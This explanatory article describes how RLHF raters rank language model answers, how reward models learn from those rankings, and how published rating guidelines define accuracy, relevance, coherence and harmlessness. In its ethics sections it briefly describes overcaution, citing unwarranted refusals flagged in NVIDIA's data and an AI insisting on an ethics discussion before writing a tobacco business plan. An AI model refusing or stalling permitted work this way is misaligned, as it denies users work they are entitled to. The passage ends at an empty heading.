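# The criteria human raters use to rank language model outputs, and what reward models learn from them

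## How does a rater's ranking train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers in research papers, compare several answers to the same request and record which they prefer. They judge the answers by criteria such as accuracy, relevance, coherence or the avoidance of harm. A separate model learns to predict the raters' choices, and further training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that this second model predicts raters would prefer.

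RLHF comes late in a model's training. In the long first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a document generator. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since web pages do both. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and most providers rely heavily on RLHF for this.

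Training uses comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, adds a practical reason: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

### One prompt, several answers

The standard worked example is still InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Researchers had already used RLHF on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended RLHF to nearly anything a customer might type.

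OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user submits). OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these examples. The resulting model is the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the actions. Here, the policy is the language model, and its actions are the words it produces. "Base" means the model has not yet been trained on preferences.

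OpenAI next collected comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it answers the same prompt differently each time, and OpenAI sampled between four and nine answers per prompt. A published screenshot of the rating page shows a request to summarise a news article, with five candidate summaries about parrots. In one, researchers have found that parrots imitate human speech with ease. In another, parrots understand numbers up to six, and in a third, green-winged parrots can tell apart two noises that differ only in the order of their sounds.

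The rater scored each summary from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Then the rater ranked all five summaries from best to worst, with ties allowed. For both steps, raters followed rating guidelines, the written instructions that define the criteria and explain how to weigh them. The criteria in InstructGPT's guidelines were that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless.

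### The forms a judgement can take

Some developers collect other judgments instead of a full ranking. The simplest task is to choose the better of two answers. A graded preference also records how much better the chosen answer is. On a typical five-point scale, 1 means answer A is much better, 3 means a tie, and 5 means answer B is much better. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which had no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. An absolute score rates one answer by itself, for example from 1 to 5 or, most crudely, with the thumbs-up button in a chat application.

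Most of this detail is dropped before training. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps absolute scores separately. Anthropic also reduced its eight-point scale to a binary label. A rater who found A slightly better and a rater who found it vastly better therefore produce the same label. Absolute scores can also be converted into pairs. The UltraFeedback team did this with its dataset by matching the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

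A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which one the rater preferred. Ranking is an efficient way to collect these pairs, since ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. OpenAI used every pair except the ties. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each of nine answers can appear in up to eight of them. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the model overfitted after a single pass through the data, memorising its examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. They solved this by grouping all the pairs from each prompt into a single training example.

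### From comparisons to scores

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is a language model whose final layer has been replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number instead of predicting the next word. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest model it helped to train had 175 billion.

No rater ever supplied the number that the reward model produces. Training has to find scores that would make the raters' actual choices likely, and for that it needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

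P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability that a rater prefers it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0 because only the gap matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI chose to shift the scale so that the answers raters had written themselves averaged zero.

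Fitting the reward model means making a quantity known as the loss as small as possible. For each prompt, InstructGPT's loss was

loss = − average over all pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and σ is the Bradley-Terry function above, applied to the gap between their scores. If a rater preferred answer A to answer B and the reward model scores A two points higher, the loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores A two points lower. Each training step changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Pairs scored in the wrong order have a large effect on that change, while pairs already in the right order with a wide gap have almost none.

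The reward model has to compress everything the guidelines asked for into a single number. Lambert's list of what it compresses includes helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own psychology and culture and the design of the rating page. For example, a rater might compare two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine. Answer A gives the right dose in one curt line, while answer B is warm and well laid out but gets the dose wrong. A rater who misses the mistake picks B, and the data records only "B over A", with no reason attached. Higher scores for warmth, length, tidy layout or even the wrong dose itself would all explain that label. Only other pairs can separate these explanations, and only if they include cases where the criteria conflict, such as warm answers that lose to accurate ones.

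InstructGPT's raters recorded some of their reasons by answering yes-or-no questions, but the reward model's loss doesn't use them. The label also records only how the outputs compare with each other. Lambert points out that every output may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just less bad than the rest.

### From scores to a trained policy

After training its reward model, OpenAI ran the last stage on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this loop 256,000 times, or about eight times per prompt. This lets a limited number of human rankings guide a very large amount of training, but it also means the policy can drift towards answers that no rater has read, where the reward model's scores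 are guesses.

To limit the drift, OpenAI charged the policy for moving away from its starting point. What the policy maximised was not the bare score but

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y, π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base policy gave it, and β sets the price. Researchers call the second term a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which sounds negligible but adds up over a long answer. Take an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and suppose the policy has become twice as likely as before to choose each of them. The logarithm of the ratio is then 200 × 0.69, or about 139, and the penalty comes to 2.8 points. That is more than the two-point gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts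 an 88% preference. OpenAI also mixed some ordinary pre-training text into this stage, because the policy had otherwise become worse at several standard language tests.

Developers can repeat the process by having raters compare answers from the improved policy and training a new reward model on those comparisons. New comparisons matter because models write differently, and preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

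Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Raters do the same work in either case. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) analyses their role, and almost all of that analysis also applies to DPO.

### How often raters agree

This process treats each label as information about the answers, but the label also depends partly on the rater. The usual check is the agreement rate, or how often two raters give the same label to the same item. Raters choosing between two answers at random would agree 50% of the time.

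The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers but did not use their labels for training. This group agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test that OpenAI used to select its training raters. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

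Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for so complex a task, but two raters still disagree on roughly one comparison in four. If each rater independently had an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer on every pair, two raters would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). Real pairs surely vary more, with some obvious and others close to a toss-up. The reward model inherits this uncertainty. In a test across five groups of raters, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose rankings it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by a group it had not seen.

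*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for rater agreement in their methodology sections. A high agreement rate would show only that raters share a standard, which may not be the one in the guidelines.

### Human preference data in 2026

In the four years since InstructGPT, other kinds of feedback have come into use alongside human comparisons. With AI feedback, a language model produces the labels instead of a human rater, at a much lower cost. With automatic checks, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs, without using anyone's preferences. Many systems still keep some human supervision to maintain quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident. Where no automatic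 check exists, the two dominant kinds of feedback are preferences and rubrics, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of specific things an answer should do.

At Anthropic, for example, the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, was standard RLHF data from chat conversations, according to the company's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic has since added documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, carefully written example answers and a wider range of training situations. It still uses preference data, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that could cover labels from people, models or both. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, still describes human feedback as central to post-training.

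It is hard for outsiders to tell how central human rankings are to training. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score was 31% for disclosure of how they acquire training data, which includes the instructions they give to data workers. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's entry for the company's o3 model, lists the instructions, the sources of human-made data, and the workers' pay and location as "Not disclosed".

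Labs normally keep their rating guidelines private. OpenAI published the full InstructGPT guidelines in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online.

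## Which criteria are raters given, and how are they defined?

Seven projects have published enough of their rating guidelines to compare. OpenAI's instructions for judging summaries of Reddit posts appear in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Google printed the instructions for its chatbot LaMDA in *LaMDA* (2022), and DeepMind listed the rules for its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). The volunteers who built the OpenAssistant dataset worked from the *Guidelines* of LAION, the non-profit that organised their work. The longest instructions are from the chip maker NVIDIA, which released them with about 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The other two projects are InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2.

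| Project | Year | Criteria | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | For comparing: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style. For scoring: coherence, accuracy, coverage, overall quality | Choice between two summaries; separate scores from 1 to 7 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | Sensible, specific, interesting, factually correct, safe | Labels on one reply at a time, with no comparison |
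| InstructGPT | 2022 | Helpful, truthful, harmless | Ranking of four to nine answers; score from 1 to 7; yes-or-no labels |
| Sparrow | 2022 | Best reply overall; 23 rules on harm, misinformation and helpfulness | Choice of the best of two to five replies; five-point verdict on whether a conversation broke a rule |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Helpfulness; safety | Choice between two answers, with four degrees of preference |
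| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Accuracy and helpfulness first; also politeness, humour, creativity, violence | Ranking of several replies; labels and scales |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity, complexity | Scores from 1 to 5; choice between two answers, with three degrees of preference |

Only some of these judgements trained a reward model. Google used LaMDA's labels to train classifiers and never collected preferences between replies. In OpenAI's summary project, the reward model learned from comparisons, which raters made using the list that starts with essence, meaning how well the summary represents the post. Accuracy was third on that list, and OpenAI gave more weight to the qualities near the top. It said there were no strict rules for trading one quality against another, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.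 The fuller definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage were for the 1-to-7 scores that OpenAI collected for evaluation.

InstructGPT's published definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless come from the instructions for the final evaluation, but Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above the other two when labeling the training data. OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project, so no single version applied to all the labels.

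Later papers reuse the 2020 definitions. The raters in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) received them almost word for word, and a prompt printed in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes them with small changes.

Raters also learn the criteria from examples. DeepMind gave Sparrow's raters 5 to 10 practice tasks and showed them the correct answer, with an explanation, after each one. It kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. OpenAI worried that its raters' standards would drift over the months, so most batches included comparisons between the same model's summaries and human-written ones. The rate at which raters preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

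### Accuracy

People use the word "accuracy" to mean that an answer is true, that it is faithful to a text the user supplied, such as an article to summarise, or that it is honest, meaning that it matches what the speaker believes. An answer can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistakes, and an honest answer can be false if the speaker is mistaken.

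OpenAI's summary guidelines cover only faithfulness to the source text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a summary is accurate if it adds nothing to the post, doesn't mix up the people in it and doesn't mislead. A summary with any unsupported detail could score at most 5 out of 7. One substantial addition or contradiction lowered the score to 4, and a score of 1 meant the summary was completely wrong or made up. OpenAI later shortened the definition to one line for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021): everything in the summary should faithfully reflect the original passage.

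By this standard a true statement can count as an error, as OpenAI found when its raters scored summaries of news articles. The raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on overall quality. Researchers examined 20 cases where the gap was 3 points or more, and in 10 of them the reference summary contained information that was missing from the article. The references were probably "highlights" from the news sites, written for someone who had already seen the headline, so the extra information may well have been true. But the raters had only the article, so to them the information looked invented.

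For LaMDA's raters, "factually correct" meant in practice that a claim agreed with search results. Google told them to verify every factual claim with a search tool. If any of the information went beyond the general consensus in the results, the reply counted as not factually correct. If the matter was debated or impossible to verify, the rater chose "Not Sure".

Sparrow was held to a looser standard. One of its rules was to make only statements that "could plausibly be true", so a false but believable date would not break it. DeepMind partly made up for this by asking raters a separate question. Sparrow could search Google and show a short extract from a web page beside its reply, and raters judged whether the extract convinced them that the reply was correct. This question also measures faithfulness, but to a web page instead of the article.

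NVIDIA's correctness criterion requires a response to contain no mistakes or hallucinations (invented facts) and to cover everything the instruction required. Whether a response is correct can also change over time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many times Spain has won the European football championship. "Three times (1964, 2008, 2012)" was right until July 2024, when Spain won again. Raters were to mark such an answer as outdated and take points off, unless it gave the date up to which it was true.

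OpenAI's "truthful" criterion covers both truth and faithfulness. A truthful output doesn't make up details when summarising, state clear falsehoods about the world or mislead. The guidelines give "It's not totally clear" as a bad answer to the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" The answer states nothing false about Clinton, but it should have refuted the false premise that she went to jail.

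Ouyang and colleagues left honesty out of that definition because they couldn't measure it. They took their criteria from a framework that Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a good assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. To measure honesty, they would have had to compare each output with the model's "belief" about the right answer, and they had no way to read beliefs off a large neural network. They measured truthfulness instead, which can be checked without knowing the model's beliefs. They looked at how often a model made things up when its answer should have come only from the supplied text, and how it did on TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that people often get wrong. They conceded that this captures only a small part of truthfulness.

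The substitution affects what a reward model can learn from a label. Raters mark down a false answer by the same amount whether the language model had learned the falsehood as fact or had learned the right answer but produced something else. They also score a confident guess that happens to be right as highly as an answer the model knew.

Some guidelines come a little closer to measuring honesty by crediting admissions of ignorance, although raters still can't tell whether an admission is sincere. LAION had raters rank a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. NVIDIA didn't deduct points when a response declined to answer for lack of recent knowledge, as long as it explained why.

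Criteria differ on claims that a chatbot makes about itself, such as that it watched a film with its sister last night. Google excluded statements about the speaker from the factual claims that LaMDA's raters checked, reasoning that nobody can verify them objectively. The same claim would break one of Sparrow's rules, which forbids pretending to have a human identity or life history, including family and memories.

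### Relevance

Relevance is rarely a separate criterion. Most projects treat it as part of helpfulness, so a rater who wants to penalise an off-topic answer has to work out which criterion covers it.

InstructGPT's guidelines treat relevance as part of being "helpful". A helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly. It doesn't ramble, repeat information from the question, or add context that the user didn't supply. If a user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the output shouldn't assume that the user is busy this week but free next weekend. If the user asks for an email to Socrates, the output can invent context freely. Raters also give outputs yes-or-no labels, two of which concern relevance: whether the output failed to follow the instruction, and whether it satisfied an explicit constraint,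 such as a limit of two paragraphs.

To apply these criteria, raters had to know what the user wanted, but they had not written most of the prompts. OpenAI told them to infer the intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if it was very unclear. The training data therefore reflects relevance to the intent the rater inferred, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged might differ from what the user had in mind.

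Summaries don't answer a question, so OpenAI used coverage as a criterion instead. A summary with good coverage contains the information a reader needs to understand the situation in the post, and it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. For book summaries, good coverage means that everything in the summary is important and nothing more important is missing.

Coverage and accuracy can conflict. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and afraid of bursting into tears in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. It covered both problems, but she never explicitly expressed doubts about trying on dresses. The other summary was entirely accurate but mentioned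 only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, so it missed the general sense of the post. Four raters chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. OpenAI picked this example to illustrate the conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur.

LaMDA had its own criterion, specificity, which is close to relevance. A reply is specific if it relates closely to what the other person said. If someone says "I love tennis", a remark about Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. Sparrow had two rules, to stay on topic and to address the user's queries clearly. DeepMind also taught Sparrow's reward model about relevance without asking raters to judge it. During training, it added to each comparison a random reply from elsewhere in the data. The random reply always lost, which helped the reward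 model give off-topic answers low scores.

NVIDIA's guidelines treat relevance as part of other criteria. A response loses points for correctness if it misses part of the request or gives a bullet list when the user asked for a table, and it loses points for coherence if it includes irrelevant material. An entirely irrelevant response matches the description of the lowest score on both. However, Wang and colleagues listed relevance as a separate factor, alongside correctness, coherence and instruction following, in a shorter version of these instructions that they wrote for a language model judge.

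Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that recruits people to produce training data, treats completeness as part of accuracy. It defines an accurate output as one that contains accurate information, doesn't mislead and "includes all relevant information". An answer that omits relevant information would therefore count as unhelpful in one project, incorrect in another and inaccurate in a third.

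### Coherence

A recipe can be incoherent because a step is unclear, the steps are in the wrong logical order (baking before mixing), or the details are inconsistent (four servings at the top of the page and six at the bottom). It may also be badly spelled, although a cook could still follow it.

OpenAI's 2020 definition of coherence is mostly about clarity. A coherent summary is easy to understand on its own and free of English errors, with clarity mattering more than grammar. A summary that nobody could understand scored 1, and one with mistakes or confusing phrases that made it a bit hard to follow scored 4. For book summaries, OpenAI removed grammar from the definition and added logic. It told raters to ignore the passage and judge whether the summary was confusing, ambiguous or logically incoherent. A summary of the wrong book could therefore get full marks for coherence.

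For news articles, OpenAI asked raters to pay less attention to how smoothly the sentences flowed. The reference summaries had started out as bullet points, and OpenAI didn't want them to lose points for that.

NVIDIA's definition also requires a coherent response to be consistent, which means that it doesn't contradict itself or anything earlier in the conversation, or change style without a reason. Raters could tick boxes for contradictions, repetition, irrelevant information, awkward phrasing and the wrong language. The deduction for the wrong language depended on how much trouble it would cause the user. An English response to a Chinese prompt lost 2 points, because raters could assume that the user knew English, and a Japanese response lost 4. Raters mostly ignored small grammar mistakes, but could use them to choose between two responses that otherwise looked equal. LAION was stricter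 and told its raters to penalise replies that were hard to read because of poor formatting, missing capitals or other errors.

Projects also draw the line between coherence and accuracy in different places. LaMDA's raters first judged whether a reply made sense, and Google told them to answer no if they were in doubt or if anything seemed "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". A fluent, well-ordered reply with a false date would therefore be marked as not making sense. For the question about Hillary Clinton, OpenAI treated a failure to correct the false premise as a lack of truthfulness. NVIDIA puts the checkbox for this fault under coherence, but also mentions the fault under correctness in its rules for ranking two responses.

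Comparing results across datasets by criterion name is risky because the same name can have different definitions. If one reward model predicts "coherence" well and another predicts it badly, the reason may be that one group of raters judged only whether the prose was clear, while the other also looked for contradictions and padding.

### Ethics

Definitions of the ethics criterion vary most in length. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* described a good dialogue to its raters as one that is "both helpful and harmless". Mercor defines a harmless output in one sentence, as one that poses no physical, mental or social harm to people. OpenAI's definition for InstructGPT also covers harm to equipment, property, the environment, and institutions or resources that people's wellbeing depends on. It gives examples, such as treating people with kindness, avoiding threats, and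 not writing sexual or violent content unless the user asks for it.

*LaMDA* is at the other end, with Google listing 22 kinds of content under three headings. The first, risks of harm, includes instructions for violent crime, personal information that could lead to identity theft, and advice about investments or taxes. The second, unjust impacts on people, includes slurs, claims that one group is less intelligent than another, and comparisons of people to animals or disease. The third covers misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, such as a position for or against a political party. An answer that backed a candidate would count as unsafe under this list even if it were polite and factually correct.

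Sparrow's rules are narrower and shorter. DeepMind wrote separate rules for problems such as threats, insults, stereotypes and sexual aggression, and avoided umbrella terms like "toxicity", which earlier researchers had found ambiguous. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. Raters answered on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", and DeepMind discarded the conversations they marked "unsure". Each rule had to make sense on its own because a rater might get a different one for the next conversation.

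Narrow rules did not always make judging easier. Raters agreed moderately on a broad rule DeepMind included against any statement that could be considered harmful, but they agreed little on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

The items on a long list can also get very different numbers of ratings. To train the reward model for Sparrow's rules, DeepMind collected 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions, 517 for the rule against threats and 284 for the rule against sexual aggression. DeepMind had fewer ratings on the more harmful topics because it turned to them later and limited how much of that material raters had to read, out of concern for their wellbeing.

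The projects also disagree about what a model should say, for example when a user asks which painkiller to use for a bad back. Google wanted LaMDA to avoid medical advice altogether. Sparrow had to suggest seeing a doctor but could discuss biology and medicine in general. An OpenAssistant reply could answer the question if it warned of the dangers, reminded the user that language models make mistakes, and told them to consult a professional before acting. OpenAI objected only to bad advice, though it counted medicine among the high-stakes subjects. NVIDIA's raters would have flagged the prompt instead of comparing the answers.

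NVIDIA kept most ethical questions out of its ratings. Its staff removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before rating began, and raters flagged any that were left. Raters were told to do this whatever the user's purpose, even if a novelist wanted the ingredients for a fictional character's bomb. None of the five scores measures harmlessness, though raters could tick a box under correctness labeled "Contains unwarranted refusal". A reward model trained only on this dataset would get examples of needless refusals scoring poorly but hardly any of necessary refusals scoring well. For Llama 2, Meta instead collected separate comparisons for safety and helpfulness, with different instructions for each.

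### Why OpenAI dropped "potentially harmful"

Early in the InstructGPT project, raters marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this criterion because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. An abusive paragraph does damage if a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it could help someone build a filter for abusive language. The raters had especially little information about intended use because the prompts came from an OpenAI web page where customers tried out the models, not from finished products.

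Ouyang and colleagues replaced the label with questions about what the text contains. Sorted by subject, all the yes-or-no labels in the published set were:

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Following the request | Fails to follow the correct instruction or task; satisfies the constraint in the instruction |
| Truthfulness | Hallucination |
| Harmful content | Sexual content; violent content; encourages or fails to discourage violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm; denigrates a protected class; gives harmful advice |
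| Suitability for an assistant | Inappropriate for a customer assistant; expresses an opinion; expresses a moral judgement |

Most of these criteria don't require raters to predict anything. A rater can see whether a paragraph is violent without knowing who will read it. "Inappropriate for a customer assistant" does depend on how the output will be used, but the use is the same every time, so raters no longer have to imagine their own. "Gives harmful advice" still requires some prediction, because the rater has to consider what would happen if someone followed the advice.

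Sexual content, denigration and the other specific faults covered by the concrete questions turned up so rarely in customers' prompts that OpenAI could not find statistically significant differences between its models on them. It reported differences only on the labels for appropriateness for a customer assistant and hallucination, and on the two about following instructions. Harmlessness itself remained one of the three criteria in the guidelines, and raters weighed it as part of the overall ranking.

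When OpenAI tested its models for toxic language, it defined toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", and raters scored each output's toxicity from 0 to 2. They also scored relative toxicity, which is how toxic the output was compared with what one would expect from the input. A mildly insulting output could therefore rate as less toxic than expected if the input was vicious.

### NVIDIA's raters and their order of priorities

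A definition such as "no mistakes" is of little use to raters who can't recognise a mistake, so Wang and colleagues divided their dataset by the knowledge it required. Raters of science and mathematics needed a degree in a relevant subject, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. The requirements for general prompts were lower. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model.

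The instructions varied by subject too. Raters of code also considered whether a program followed established coding styles and had enough comments to be readable.

Each rater scored both responses from 1 to 5 on the five criteria and then chose between them. NVIDIA told raters to base that choice first on helpfulness, which sums up overall quality, then on correctness, and then on coherence. They were to consider length and complexity only if the responses tied on everything else. The helpfulness scores had to be consistent with the ranking. Finally, raters wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for their choice.

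Three to five people judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest to one another. If these differed by more than two points on the preference scale, it discarded the pair. Agreement on the remaining pairs was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure isn't comparable to the roughly 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters, because the scales are different and NVIDIA had already removed the outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs.

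Even with instructions this detailed, raters from two companies, Scale AI and Translated, showed different rating patterns. Scale AI's raters, who judged responses to general prompts, science and code, most often called one response "better". Raters from Translated, who covered other languages, gave judgements that clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the responses closer in quality.

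### One prompt under two sets of guidelines

Suppose that a user asks, "Who wrote *Frankenstein*, and where did the idea come from?"

Answer A is six paragraphs long. It correctly gives the author, Mary Shelley, and the publication date, 1818, and explains that she got the idea near Lake Geneva in 1816, after Lord Byron proposed that everyone in the group write a ghost story. But it digresses into the volcanic eruption that ruined that summer's weather and a short biography of Byron, and it repeats part of the story.

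Answer B is three clear sentences long. It names Mary Shelley and includes the same story about Byron, but it wrongly dates the novel's first publication to 1831, when a revised edition appeared.

LAION's rules favour A because they put accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" and rank factually incorrect replies below those that admit to not knowing. Read literally, the rules place B below a reply of "I don't know", even though B answers both parts of the question correctly. A would lose some credit for burying the information in superfluous detail, but the rules don't specify how much.

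Under NVIDIA's guidelines, the result is much closer. A gets 5 for correctness and perhaps 3 for coherence, which is the score for blatant repetition and a lot of irrelevant content. B gets 5 for coherence and probably 3 for correctness, since a 4 allows missing details but no false ones. Neither can get full marks for helpfulness, because that requires an accurate answer with no unnecessary information.

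The size of B's mistake then matters. Wang and colleagues told raters to consider the overall impact of errors, not count them. For the question "Who won the Euro 2024?", they say a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that gets only the team wrong. The user didn't ask for the date of *Frankenstein* either, so a rater following the instructions might treat that error as minor, give B 4 for helpfulness and A 3, and call B slightly better. Another rater, also following the instructions, might give both a 4, turn to correctness as the next priority and call A slightly better.

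If NVIDIA's three raters split in this way, their average rounds to zero, which counts as a tie. NVIDIA leaves ties out of reward model training, so its reward model would learn nothing from this pair, while a model trained on OpenAssistant's rankings would learn to score A above B. If the user had asked only when *Frankenstein* was first published, the false date would be the whole answer, and A would win under both sets of guidelines.

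## Who chooses the criteria?

The developer training the model usually chooses the criteria, and often agrees on the rating guidelines with the company that supplies the raters. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they sign a contract and then settle on very detailed instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The developer uses the early batches to narrow its goals and improve the process, so it works out some of its criteria while raters are already applying them. It expects to discard more of the data from these batches than from later ones.

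OpenAI did much the same for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages. Their answers in the chat room served as additional guidelines that someone reading only the written instructions would not see.

### How OpenAI screened its raters

A developer also shapes the labels by choosing who provides them. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates in four ways:

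- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and researchers compared the results with their own labels.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- They wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

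OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on each of the two comparisons and a score of 6 on the written replies. These cutoffs were flexible, and the final choice was subjective. It asked about cultural groups because it wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content in many areas. It said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. Most of the raters it hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 75% were under 35.

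The screening may not have changed the main result much. Raters who had not taken the test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. But this is weak evidence, because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, a gap wide enough for people with quite different standards to agree on. It is also weak because both groups came from the same suppliers.

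### Published statements of intended behaviour

Some developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it trains its models to follow the document's principles. Its stated goals include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so criteria based on the Spec would serve the company's interests as well as the user's.

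*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI writes the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from across the company approve the final version. The text usually describes behaviour that OpenAI wants now or within three months. OpenAI uses the Spec to guide training and evaluation, but the post doesn't mention raters, so it doesn't show whether their guidelines come from the Spec.

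If raters did use the Spec, they could settle some comparisons that a one-word criterion leaves open. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. One answer supplies the plan, and the other says the ethics must be discussed first. A rater told only to prefer "harmless" answers might well choose the second, which OpenAI counts as a violation of the Spec.

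The constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 is closer to a set of rating guidelines. A language model, in place of human raters, uses its principles to compare answers. One principle is to choose the answer that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained models with this method in *Collective Constitutional AI* and used human labels only for helpfulness, so the developer's published principles were the criteria for harmlessness.

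### Defining the criteria or leaving them to raters

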